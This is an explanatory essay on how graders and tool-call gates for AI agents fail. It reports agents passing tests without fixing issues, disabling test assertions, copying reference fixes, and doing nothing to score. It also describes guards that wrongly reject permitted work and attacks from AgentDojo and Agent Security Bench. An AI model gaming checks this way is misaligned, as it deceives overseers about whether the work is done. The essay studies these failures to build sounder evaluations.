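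*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports a far lower figure for DeepSWE. Of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, 542 behaved differently from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the task. Two models working separately both judged 47 of these wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of the passes. Rajan calls the 12 a lower bound. The two studies used different models and runs, but much of the gap between 0.9% and 43.5% must come from their different standards of proof. Until people label a sample of the disputed patches, the two figures should be quoted together.

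Rajan also measured how often agents could deliberately pass the tests without fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference solution for 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 28 or 29, depending on the run, so the weakness of a test suite depends partly on which model is attacking it. In the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2, the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks still accepted a wrong patch. Its engineers had generally removed tasks with weak tests instead of writing new tests, so the tasks whose weak tests they hadn't noticed remained.

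More tests don't necessarily catch more errors. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, compared each program's output with a reference program's output on random inputs. The inputs varied only in their values, not in their shape or layout in memory. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this inflated the share of programs judged correct by 31 percentage points.

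### Where the fix came from

Passing a test suite also doesn't show whether the agent worked out a fix or copied it. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks.

Agents can copy from memory too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce a reference fix or the exact problem wording for at least some tasks.

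How much this copying matters depends on what the grader is for. A company that wants a bug fixed may be happy with a copy of the official fix, and the grader is right to accept it, but the same pass is worthless as a measure of programming ability. An evaluator has to read the transcript to catch the copying or block network access to prevent it. Hamin and Edelman, at the US government's AI testing centre CAISI, searched old transcripts of SWE-bench Verified runs and found that agents had succeeded by looking up newer code in at least 0.1% of runs and by disabling the tests' assertions in at least 0.2%.

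### Comparing the final database

When an agent changes records, the grader can compare the resulting records with the expected ones. The refund grader described earlier does this for a few fields of a single order, so it returns pass even if the agent correctly refunds order A17 but also deletes the delivery address on someone else's order.

Zhu and colleagues advise checking the parts of the state that the task should leave alone as well as the parts it should change. The shop could do this by building the whole expected database from a copy made before the run:

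```python
import copy

def grader(before, after, order_id, expected):
    target = copy.deepcopy(before)
    target[order_id].update(expected)
    return "pass" if after == target else "fail"
```

Now any stray change to an order fails the run, much as it does in τ²-bench. But the check also produces more false rejects. If the refund tool also records the time of the refund, `after` never equals `target`, and every correct run fails until the author excludes that field. A task may also have several acceptable endings. If a customer would accept either a refund or a replacement lamp and the target lists only the refund, an agent that sends the lamp fails. The target should cover every final state of the records that a successful agent could produce.

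Even an exact comparison covers only the database, so it misses an email to the wrong customer. It also ignores the sequence of events. Suppose the agent refunds 240 dollars on order A17, notices the mistake and takes 120 back. The record shows a refund of 120, as expected, and the grader returns pass, although the customer saw both transactions. If the steps matter to the shop, it needs a gate or a check on the log of calls.

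### Passing by doing nothing

When a customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, the final database should be the same as the initial one. In the older τ-bench, this was true of 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty replies, and couldn't look up a booking or read a fare rule, passed all of these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

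The same weakness affects how to read the results for gates. In the version of τ²-bench with 24 such airline tasks out of 50, an agent that did nothing could score up to 48%, depending on how the benchmark's check on messages to the customer treats silence. That is more than Reddy and colleagues' agent scored with its gates. A gate that refused every change might therefore have looked like an improvement, even though it would not have served any customer with a valid request.

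A simple way to make sure a code check doesn't pass an agent that did nothing is to submit an empty patch and confirm that it fails. Dan and colleagues report that an empty patch fails on all 642 tasks in their repaired benchmark, and that the reference solution passes on all of them. When the agent should refuse a request, the database stays unchanged whether it refuses correctly or does nothing. The grader therefore needs to check something else, such as whether the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it couldn't be changed.

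The do-nothing result is one of several in the paper by Zhu and colleagues, whose main contribution is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist covers two separate issues: whether a pass means that the agent completed the task, and whether completing the task requires the ability the benchmark claims to measure. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with the first issue, seven had problems with the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. Researchers still use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to its own benchmark and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

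### Inspecting files and applications

When a task has no database or test suite, a script can open the files the agent produced or query the application it used. Someone has to decide which details count as success, and those details can be poor evidence that the agent completed the task.

OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes 46 tasks in the Chrome browser. Its graders find elements on web pages by their position or label in the page's code. By 2025, changes to live websites had broken 13 of these tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 percentage points. Using a saved copy of each website would have avoided the problem.

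The opposite error occurred in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications. For one type of attack, the grader searched the database's log for a certain command and treated a match as proof that the database had executed it, but a command can appear in the log without having run. Zhu and colleagues found that this error inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

A script may also read the right file but skip the part that matters. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways and ran the tasks' own graders on them. In 35 tasks, the grader accepted no clearly wrong output beyond its stated precision, but the graders for the other five had gaps. One of those five tasks asked for tables of results that included the location of each optimum, but the grader checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table. When Rajan replaced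 the locations with NaN ("not a number"), the output still passed.

### Searching for the right words

If the task is to find something out, the result is a piece of text. The simplest grader looks for the expected answer in it:

```python
def grader(reply, answer):
    return "pass" if answer in reply else "fail"
```

A customer asks how much money will come back for the lamp, and the right answer is 120 dollars. With `answer` set to "120", the grader gives these verdicts:

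| Reply | Verdict | |
|---|---|---|
| You will get 120 dollars back. | pass | correct |
| You will get a hundred and twenty dollars back. | fail | false reject |
| You will not get the 120 dollars back. | pass | false accept |
| You will get 1120 dollars back. | pass | false accept |
| It will be 0, 60, 120 or 340 dollars. | pass | false accept |

Requiring the whole reply to equal "120" removes the three false accepts, but it also rejects the first reply unless the instructions tell the agent to answer with the number alone. The checklist covers most of these cases: other ways of saying the same thing, extra words, negations, guesses and lists of every possible answer.

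In a few τ-bench tasks, the grader searches the reply for text from the database, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass them. Zhu and colleagues put the airline score available to such an agent at 40%, including the tasks that require no change. Rigid format requirements cause the opposite error, where correct answers fail. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which graders' unstated assumptions about the form of an answer lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

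### Retrying until the grader accepts

Developers often let an agent try again until its work passes. Suppose that 10% of an agent's attempts are correct, and that the grader passes 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are correct, and 95 of those pass. Another 900 are wrong, and 45 of those pass. The grader accepts 140 attempts, of which 95 are correct:

95 / (95 + 45) = 68%

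So a grader that is right 95% of the time on either kind of attempt still leaves almost a third of the accepted work wrong, because wrong attempts are so much more common. In general, if a share p of attempts is correct, and the grader passes a share a of correct attempts and a share b of wrong ones, the share of accepted work that is correct is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The number of retries doesn't appear in the formula. If each attempt is independent of the others, the first one to pass has the same 68% chance of being correct whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth. Retrying only makes it more likely that something passes:

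| Attempts allowed | Correct result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 17.0% | 47.0% |
| 20 | 64.5% | 30.6% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 67.8% | 32.1% | 0.1% |

After 50 attempts, the agent has almost always delivered a result, but the result is wrong in about one task in three. After a single attempt, it has delivered a wrong result in fewer than one task in twenty.

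In practice, retries usually give worse results than this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent gets 20% of attempts right on half the tasks and none on the other half, which is still 10% on average. With one attempt per task, 68% of the accepted results are correct, as before. With unlimited retries, every task eventually yields an accepted result, including those the agent can't do. Then 83% of the accepted results are correct in the easier half and none in the harder half, or 41% overall.

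The grader's errors aren't independent across attempts. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a fixed test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. If an agent tends to make a mistake that the tests miss, it will soon submit that mistake and pass. Zhang cites Stroebl and colleagues (2024), who found that false accepts limit what retrying can achieve, whatever the computing budget.

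Under the original assumptions, 68% of accepted work is correct. Passing every correct attempt instead of 95% of them would raise that share only to 69%, while cutting the pass rate for wrong attempts from 5% to 1% would raise it to 91%. Improving the agent so that half of its attempts were correct would raise it to 95%, even with the original grader.

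## Which rules code can decide, and where intent is lost

The shop's owner asked for "no refund over 500 dollars", and neither the owner nor the programmer noticed that this could mean 500 dollars per refund or per order. The programmer wrote the gate to check each refund separately, so it would let the agent pay out 620 dollars on order B42 as two refunds of 310. If the owner meant 500 dollars per order, that is 120 dollars too much, even though the script applied its rule correctly.

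The repair is to compare the limit with the order's running total:

```python
    if order["refunded"] + args["amount"] > LIMIT:
        return "reject"
```

Now the second call fails, since 310 + 310 is more than 500. If the owner had meant 500 dollars per customer per month, the gate would need a different total, which it could still compute from the database.

Then the owner adds another rule: refund a customer only if the shop wronged them. Code can't check this by computing a total. The database holds what the carrier reported and what the warehouse scanned, but not whether the lamp was already cracked when the customer opened the box. A programmer could substitute a rule that code can check against the database, such as refunding only if the carrier lost the parcel or the warehouse has the lamp back. That check would refuse a refund to a customer who threw away a lamp that arrived cracked,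 and it would refund one who broke the lamp and sent it back. Reddy and colleagues exclude rules like the owner's new one from their method, along with any that need legal interpretation.

Anyone who notices the mistake in the 500-dollar limit can fix it, but the second rule has no such fix. Computer scientists studied the limits of automatic checks long before AI agents existed, and their results help distinguish the two cases.

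### Rules a gate can enforce by refusing

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can only halt it. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far and the one about to happen, not on what the program would do later or would have done in other circumstances. A gate on tool calls has the same limited information. It usually refuses one call and lets the agent continue, but Schneider notes that this option doesn't let a monitor enforce any more rules.

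He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. The term has nothing to do with physical danger. A rule P is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can put it right:

if a run σ breaks P, then for some i, every run that starts with the first i steps of σ breaks P

Schneider's first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. In Python, the gate needs to remember one fact:

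```python
class NoSendAfterRead:
    def __init__(self):
        self.has_read = False

    def check(self, tool_name):
        if tool_name == "send_email" and self.has_read:
            return "reject"
        if tool_name == "read_file":
            self.has_read = True
        return "allow"
```

The limit of 500 dollars per order is a safety property too. The bad thing is a payment that takes the total above 500.

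By contrast, suppose the agent must pay every refund it promises. However long the customer has waited, the refund could still come next, so at no point has the run permanently broken the rule. The gate can refuse all other calls until the agent pays, but if the agent stops making calls, the gate has nothing to refuse. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken money for a service. The monitor can keep the seller from doing anything else, but it can't make the seller deliver.

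A gate can enforce a deadline only if it controls what the deadline counts. It can enforce "within ten steps" by refusing the eleventh step, but it can't enforce "within 24 hours", because it can't stop time from passing. Both rules are safety properties, so although a gate can enforce only safety properties, it can't enforce all of them.

Some rules depend on more than one run. Suppose the shop marks some customers as suspected of fraud, and the agent must not reveal who they are. The reply "We need a few more days" reveals the suspects if only they get it, but not if every customer does. A gate that checks a single conversation can't distinguish these cases, because the difference lies in what the agent writes to other customers. Schneider calls such rules information-flow policies and shows that no monitor of this kind can enforce them exactly.

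A script can enforce a stricter rule in place of one against leaking the fraud mark. If the agent may not write to a customer at all after reading the mark, it can't leak the mark in a reply, but the stricter rule also blocks every harmless reply. Schneider points out that a monitor can forbid more than the rule requires without breaking it, and in the extreme case can forbid everything. This still qualifies as enforcement under the theory, even though the shop would see a great many false rejects.

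Even an enforceable rule can fail to capture what its author meant. The class above recognises only `send_email`, and the refund gate checks only `issue_refund`. Schneider warns that his own example works only if "send" covers every way of sending, including those deep in the system. Among other remedies, he suggests trying the formal rule on concrete scenarios. A test with two refunds on one order would have exposed the mistake in the 500-dollar limit before the shop paid out any money.

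### Holding an action back, or adding one

Besides refusing calls, a harness could hold one back until it has seen what the agent does next, or make a call that the agent left out. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) works out how much these abilities add. An edit automaton is a monitor that can halt a program, suppress single actions and insert actions of its own. It must ensure that the actions reaching the outside world obey the rule, and that a run that already obeyed the rule keeps its meaning. The second condition rules out a monitor that suppresses everything.

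One of their examples is a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them, before or after. If a program takes three apples before paying, a monitor that can only halt programs must either allow the action and risk the payment never coming, or halt the program and risk stopping a purchase that the next step would have completed. An edit automaton suppresses the taking and waits for the next action. If the program then pays for three apples, the automaton releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and cancels the purchase before any apples are taken.

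An edit automaton can hold back a program's actions until the run so far complies with a rule, then release them. For programs that eventually stop, this can enforce any rule that an algorithm can check on a single run. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. An edit automaton can't enforce every rule on those programs, but it can enforce more than safety properties. For example, it can enforce the rule that a program must eventually carry out an audit if it does anything, by withholding all actions until the audit comes.

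These results are less useful for AI agents than they seem, because the monitor has to report a suppressed action as done. A harness can do that when the tool's reply is predictable, such as "address updated", but not when the agent needs the results of a search for its next step. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't withhold an email and wait for the answer before deciding whether to send it. Delay can also change what an action does. A seat that the agent books at noon may be gone when the harness releases the call ten minutes later.

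The 2003 paper also covers monitors that must pass on each permitted action before they look at the next one. Ligatti and colleagues consider this the usual requirement for interactive programs, which need the result of one action before they can continue. Most tool calls work this way. If such a program may take any actions in any order, the monitor can again enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions. The technique is still useful where the developer controls both halves of a transaction. The shop could use one tool for the refund and the matching entry in its accounts, which either does both or does neither.

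### Judging a program before it runs

Many agents write programs and run them, so a developer may want a check that reads a program and decides whether it is harmless. Suppose someone offers a function `deletes_orders` that always gives the right answer about whether a program would delete orders. Take any program `p` that doesn't touch the orders, and put it into this one:

```python
def job():
    p()                   # may or may not finish
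    delete_all_orders()
```

The new program deletes the orders only if `p` finishes, so the function could determine whether any such program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every question about what programs compute, except questions that have the same answer for every program.

The theorem applies to what a program does, not to its text. A script can always determine whether a program contains the word `DELETE`, but the word is weak evidence that the program deletes anything. It may appear in a harmless comment, and a program that reads its commands from a file can delete orders without containing it. A check on what agent-written code does will therefore reject some harmless programs, accept some harmful ones or sometimes give no answer, and the developer can choose which. A cautious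 check accepts only programs built from a short list of permitted operations. It may reject few harmless programs in practice, because many programs that a shop's agent writes are short and simple, and the theorem doesn't rule out a correct answer for any particular program.

A trial run with a time limit doesn't avoid the problem, since `p` may take longer than the limit. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) counts such trials among the methods that judge a program in advance. By its definition, those methods can enforce only rules that an algorithm can decide for every program.

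It is often easier to enforce the rule while the program runs. Hamlen and colleagues use the example of a program that must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that starts the computer. A monitor only has to watch for a forbidden write, and it can stop the first one. Similarly, the shop can run the agent's programs under a database account that has no right to delete orders, so nobody needs to predict what a program will do. A grader for code changes has no equivalent option, because it has to judge whether a patch computes the right result for every possible input. It runs a sample of tests instead, so it misses some errors.

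### When nobody can state the right answer

A grader needs a way to tell a right result from a wrong one. Software testers call this a test oracle, and call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr et al., 2015) surveys the research on it.

Suppose the shop's agent plans a delivery route to 40 customers, and the shop doesn't know the shortest route. A grader can still check that the agent's route visits every customer and is shorter than the one the driver uses now. It can also compare two of the agent's answers. If the agent's route for 40 customers is 80 kilometres long, the shortest route for any 39 of them is at most 80 kilometres, because the van could follow the same route and skip one stop. If the agent returns an 85-kilometre route for those 39, the grader can reject it without having the shortest route to compare against. Testers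 call this a metamorphic test. A route can pass all of these checks and still be ten kilometres too long, so passing them doesn't confirm that the route is the shortest.

The question of whether a customer was wronged may have no right answer. Two experienced managers can hear the same complaint, agree on every fact and still decide differently. The shop can measure how often this happens by having both of them judge the same 100 complaints separately. If they disagree on 20, no grader can match both managers on more than 80. Once a script matches both on those 80, improving it further only brings it closer to one manager's opinion, and the owner has to decide which manager it should follow.

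### When a better score means a worse result

Developers also use a grader's verdicts as a score to improve, by choosing the agent that scores best or by training a model on the scores. The score is a proxy, a stand-in for what the developer wants. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when improving a proxy can make the real result worse.

In their paper, a policy is an agent's whole way of behaving: what it does, or how likely it is to do each thing, in every situation. Let J₁(π) be the average true value of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average proxy score. The two measures are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

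J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

That is, π gets the better score but π′ is better for the developer. If no such pair exists, the measures are unhackable.

Suppose the shop's agent handles complaints in batches of 100 and gets a point for each customer who marks a complaint as solved. The shop is considering three policies, here with invented values:

| Policy | True value to the shop | Score | Score capped at 70 |
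|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every refund | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigate each complaint | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Refund everyone | 20 | 95 | 70 |

The score is hackable because moving from investigation to refunding everyone raises it from 70 to 95 but lowers the true value from 60 to 20. The shop therefore caps the score at 70 points per batch, reasoning that about 30 in 100 complaints are unfounded. Those two policies now tie, so no pair is in the wrong order and the capped score is unhackable for these three policies. It still isn't a good score, because a developer who picks a top scorer may get the policy worth 20.

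The cap also stops working once the agent can choose at random. For example, an agent could investigate each batch with 90% probability and otherwise refuse everything. Its average true value would be 0.9 × 60 = 54, and its average capped score would be 0.9 × 70 = 63. Switching to refunding everyone would raise the capped score to 70 but lower the true value to 20, so the capped score is still hackable.

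The main theorem generalises this to an agent that may follow any policy, including random ones. Two measures are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The average value of a policy is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so a slight change in the agent's behaviour changes both averages slightly. If two policies tie on only one measure, such a change is enough to make the measures rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds if the agent follows only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. With a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that does more than copy the true ranking, such as the capped score in the table, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently.

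Another example shows what a score can safely leave out. A household wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values each room equally. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the household would prefer. Roughly, leaving things out is harmless if all of them together matter no more than any single thing the score includes. By that standard, a grader that tests ten of a task's fifty requirements is safe only if the other forty together matter no more than any one of the ten.

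Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable score does not guarantee hacking, and they call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". It counts every reversal, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find the policy. It even counts cases where an excellent policy scores poorly, though they remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. In an experiment they cite, by Pan and colleagues (2022), training on deliberately imperfect scores led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem also assumes a finite number of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It takes the true value of each policy as given, but the shop has no such value for wronged customers.

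In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition closer to practice. It starts from a reference policy, such as the way the shop's staff handle complaints now, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true value in situations that arise under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it is worth less than the reference policy. If the staff's work is worth 45 on the table's scale, an agent that refunds everyone is hacking the uncapped score, because it is worth only 20. If the staff's work is worth 10, the same agent counts as an improvement, even though investigating would be worth three times as much. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Laidlaw's definition suits a shop that wants to know whether an agent would make things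 worse than they are now, but it doesn't measure how much better the agent could have been.

### What a partial check is worth

A developer could reply that this matters little to a shop. Most business rules concern amounts, dates and statuses, which are in the database, and a check limited to those rules still prevents the harm they address.

The claim that code can decide most rules is plausible but unproven. The airline's cancellation gate, for instance, needed only facts in the database. But Reddy and colleagues chose that benchmark partly because code could decide its rules from the database state, so their results can't show how common such rules are in ordinary companies. They found no second independent benchmark that met all their conditions. The closest was WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks. When they tried five gates on it, only one blocked any calls, because the tasks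 rarely led the agent to break a rule.

The second half of the reply is stronger, at least for gates. Schneider shows that several monitors running on one program enforce all of their rules, so a developer can add gates one at a time without weakening the earlier ones. A gate can also make a flawed score less dangerous. Suppose the shop blocks all refunds that lack evidence, so the agent can no longer refund everyone. Of the three policies in the table, only refusal and investigation remain, and investigation ranks higher on both the score and the true value. Skalse and colleagues list limiting the available policies as one way to prevent reward hacking. A real agent would still have many other policies, though, and their theorem applies to those as well.

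A score that covers only part of an agent's work is riskier than a gate that covers only part of it. A gate on refunds leaves most of the agent's other behaviour roughly as it was. But if a developer trains an agent on a score that counts only solved complaints, the agent has a reason to neglect everything else, and the unmeasured work can get worse than it was before the score existed.

For the rule about wronged customers, the shop can let code decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. After the basic checks on the order, the gate could continue like this:

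```python
    if order["refunded"] + args["amount"] > LIMIT:
        return "reject"
    if order["carrier_status"] == "lost":
        return "allow"
    return "ask"
```

The first test relies on the carrier's report, so the shop will sometimes refund a parcel that a neighbour took in. Every other refund goes to a manager, who can ask for a photo of the lamp. If most refunds go to a manager, the gate saves little work, and the owner may be tempted to add more automatic approvals. Each one should cover a case where the managers already agree, because otherwise the script would decide a question that the shop hasn't settled.

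## Checks written by a language model

Someone has to turn each settled rule into code and update that code whenever a rule changes or the agent gets a new tool. Reddy and colleagues wrote their airline gates by hand. Yu and colleagues object that writing gates by hand only moves the bottleneck from the agent to the person who maintains them.

A language model can draft a gate of a dozen lines in seconds, and it has to do so only once. The code then checks each call in microseconds. Yu and colleagues rebuilt the system from *PolicyGuard* (2026), which instead has a second model read the conversation before every call that changes data. Their version made 347 extra model calls over 250 simulated airline conversations, which took 74% longer on average.

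### From a policy sentence to a running gate

The shop's policy in τ²-bench tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, compiles such sentences into gate rules. A program first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then reads each clause and chooses a condition and the tools it applies to. The model must choose from a fixed list of conditions that people have already coded, such as whether the agent has authenticated the customer.

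The model applied the authentication rule to every tool. In Python, the result would amount to this:

```python
def gate(tool_name, facts):
    if not facts["authenticated"]:
        return "reject"
    return "allow"
```

This looks like a faithful translation, but no conversation could get past it. The agent authenticates customers by looking them up, either by email address or by name and postcode, and the gate rejects both lookups because the agent hasn't authenticated the customer yet. NOMOS catches this mistake without using a model. A table lists the tools that can make each condition true, and a program exempts those tools from the rule:

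```python
LOOKUPS = {"find_user_id_by_email", "find_user_id_by_name_zip"}

def gate(tool_name, facts):
    if tool_name in LOOKUPS:
        return "allow"
    if not facts["authenticated"]:
        return "reject"
    return "allow"
```

When it runs, the gate uses facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent can't pass by claiming it has authenticated someone.

A model's drafts often contain rules that can't work. From five readings of each policy, the model produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. NOMOS repaired or rejected 29 of the airline rules (37%) and seven of the shop rules (13%) for such defects. Some required the customer's approval before the agent could look anything up, and others tested an argument that the tool doesn't have. After the program merged duplicates and kept only the candidates that most readings had produced, ten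 airline rules and five shop rules remained. A much larger model made some of the same mistakes. One of its airline rules required authentication, which the airline has no tool for, so the rule would have blocked every call.

A wrong argument name can also disable a rule. Yu and colleagues tested compiled rules on a simulated Slack workspace in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that the agent reads. One rule checked an argument that its tool didn't take, so it never blocked that tool, and 15 of 105 attacks resulted in a harmful call. The automatic repair replaced the condition with a broader one, which stopped all 15 attacks but cut the agent's success rate on harmless tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

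Other rules run but enforce the wrong condition. Under one telecom policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. Their test flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of the successful runs' calls to a tool, so it would miss a rule that wrongly refuses a third of those calls, or one that allows too much.

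### VeriGuard: a proof about a Python function

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have the model write the Python code itself, then try to prove the code correct. In one of their examples, an agent may not send emails to addresses outside the company. A function for this rule, in the format they require, could look like this:

```python
COMPANY = "@example.com"

def policy(arguments: dict) -> tuple[bool, str]:
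    for address in arguments["recipients"]:
        if not address.endswith(COMPANY):
            return False, "A recipient is outside the company."
    return True, "All recipients are inside the company."
```

VeriGuard produces the function in four stages:

1. A model writes the function and lists the arguments it needs. It also restates the rule as logical statements, such as "if any recipient is outside the company, deny the email".
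2. A model looks for ambiguities, such as whether a subsidiary's addresses count, and asks the user. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible interpretation.
3. A model writes tests and revises the function until it passes them all or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. A model turns the statements into a contract, and Nagini, a verification program for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies it.

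The contract has the form

{P} policy {Q}

which means that if P is true when the function starts, the function finishes and Q is true afterwards. Here P could be that `recipients` is a list of addresses, and Q that the function returns False if any of them is outside the company. Tests try a few lists, while the proof covers every list that satisfies P. Nagini can't find a proof for every correct function, given the limits on judging programs in advance, but a proof that it does find is conclusive for that function and contract.

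If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model, which may revise either the function or the contract. If it revises the contract, the next proof may succeed only because the model has weakened the rule. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a user has to confirm by hand that the formal constraints match the user's intent.

### The model that fills in the arguments

The function also needs a list of recipients. VeriGuard gets it from another language model, which reads the agent's input, its output and any other available context. In the paper's example, the agent has to email two people, but the request gives an address for only one of them and just a name for the other. The agent found the second address in an earlier step, and this other model has to put both addresses in the list.

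If the model leaves an address out of the list, the function never checks it. If the model returns an empty list, the loop has nothing to check and the function allows the email. The contract still holds and the proof remains valid, because the list contains no address outside the company, but the email may go to someone the rule was meant to exclude. Although the function is deterministic, the whole check is only as reliable as the model's reading of the text.

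Miculicich and colleagues use a model here because an agent's data may be unstructured and fixed code would be less flexible. Many tool calls don't need that flexibility. The refund gate, for example, reads `args["amount"]` from the same call the harness will carry out, so the check and the tool use the same number. A model is harder to avoid when the relevant fact appears only in the conversation, such as whether a customer has agreed to a fee.

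### How well the generated checks work

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, VeriGuard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 51.9% to zero. But asking a model whether the agent was complying with the policy instead also reduced it to zero.

The agent still completed 63.3% of its own tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% with the model as judge. That difference may come more from how VeriGuard responds to a violation than from its code. The 63.3% came from a version that stopped the forbidden tool call and told the agent which policy it had violated, so that the agent could make a new plan. When VeriGuard only blocked the forbidden action, the agent completed 38.1% of its tasks.

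The benchmark also can't show what the proof contributed, because when the researchers added the stages one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before they added the proof stage.

Another test compared VeriGuard with GuardAgent, in which a model writes and runs new checking code for each request. On Mind2Web-SC, where safety rules bar certain users from certain actions on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of the forbidden actions. GuardAgent with GPT-4 caught 80%, according to its own paper. About 9% of VeriGuard's refusals were wrong, while all of GuardAgent's were right. If VeriGuard's proofs succeeded, the wrong refusals must have come from the contracts or from the extracted arguments. Nobody can review GuardAgent's code in advance, because the model writes it only after a request arrives.

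ToolGuard (Zwerdling and colleagues, 2025) writes its code in advance and uses no model while the agent works. A model turns the policy document into a guard for each tool, then rewrites each guard until it passes tests based on model-written examples of compliance and violation. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compares its own system with ToolGuard's released airline guards on τ²-bench, using a GPT-5.4 agent that attempted each task four times.

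| Airline tasks | Success without guards | Success with ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent should refuse a change (24) | 86.5% | 96.9% |
| Agent should make a change (26) | 43.3% | 21.2% |
| All 50 | 64.0% | 57.5% |

With the guards, the agent refused forbidden changes more reliably but completed only half as many permitted ones. The most likely explanation is that the guards wrongly rejected permitted changes, though the figures don't show which failures the guards caused. The share of tasks that the agent passed on all four attempts rose from 46% to 52% because it refused more consistently. For tasks that required a change, that share stayed at 19%.

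Model-written rules can also be too lenient. Yu and colleagues cite a test of AgentSpec in which such rules for household robots missed 29% of the cases they should have caught (71% recall).

### AutoHarness: learning which moves are legal

A game program can report whether a move was legal, so a model can learn the rules from its mistakes. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, used this feedback to have Gemini 2.5 Flash write its own checks for 145 text-based games. They cite a chess competition in which illegal moves accounted for 78% of the model's losses.

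For each game, the model writes two Python functions. `propose_action(board)` suggests a move, and `is_legal_action(board, action)` decides whether a move is legal. The model then improves them in rounds:

1. A program runs the code in ten parallel games, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops when the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. It passes up to five of the failed steps to the model with their error messages.
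3. The model revises the code. If `is_legal_action` approved an illegal move, the model revises both functions. If it correctly rejected the move, the model revises only `propose_action`.
4. The program stores the new version with the earlier ones and picks one to revise next. It usually picks a version with a high share of legal moves but sometimes tries a less successful one, in case a different approach works better.

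The rounds end when every move is legal or time runs out. In the 32 games the researchers studied most closely, training took 14.5 rounds on average, with one for Peg Jump and 64 for chess. Legal moves that `is_legal_action` wrongly rejects don't trigger either revision, so the training does little to prevent false rejects.

In test runs with new random seeds, the code achieved a legal-move rate of 100% in all 145 games. The researchers then let the language model choose the moves and used `is_legal_action` to check them. If the check rejected a move, the model received a warning and tried again. They played 20 matches of each of 16 single-player games, including these six:

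| Game | Legal moves without the code | Legal moves with the code | Average reward without the code | Average reward with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 98.3% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 97.2% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
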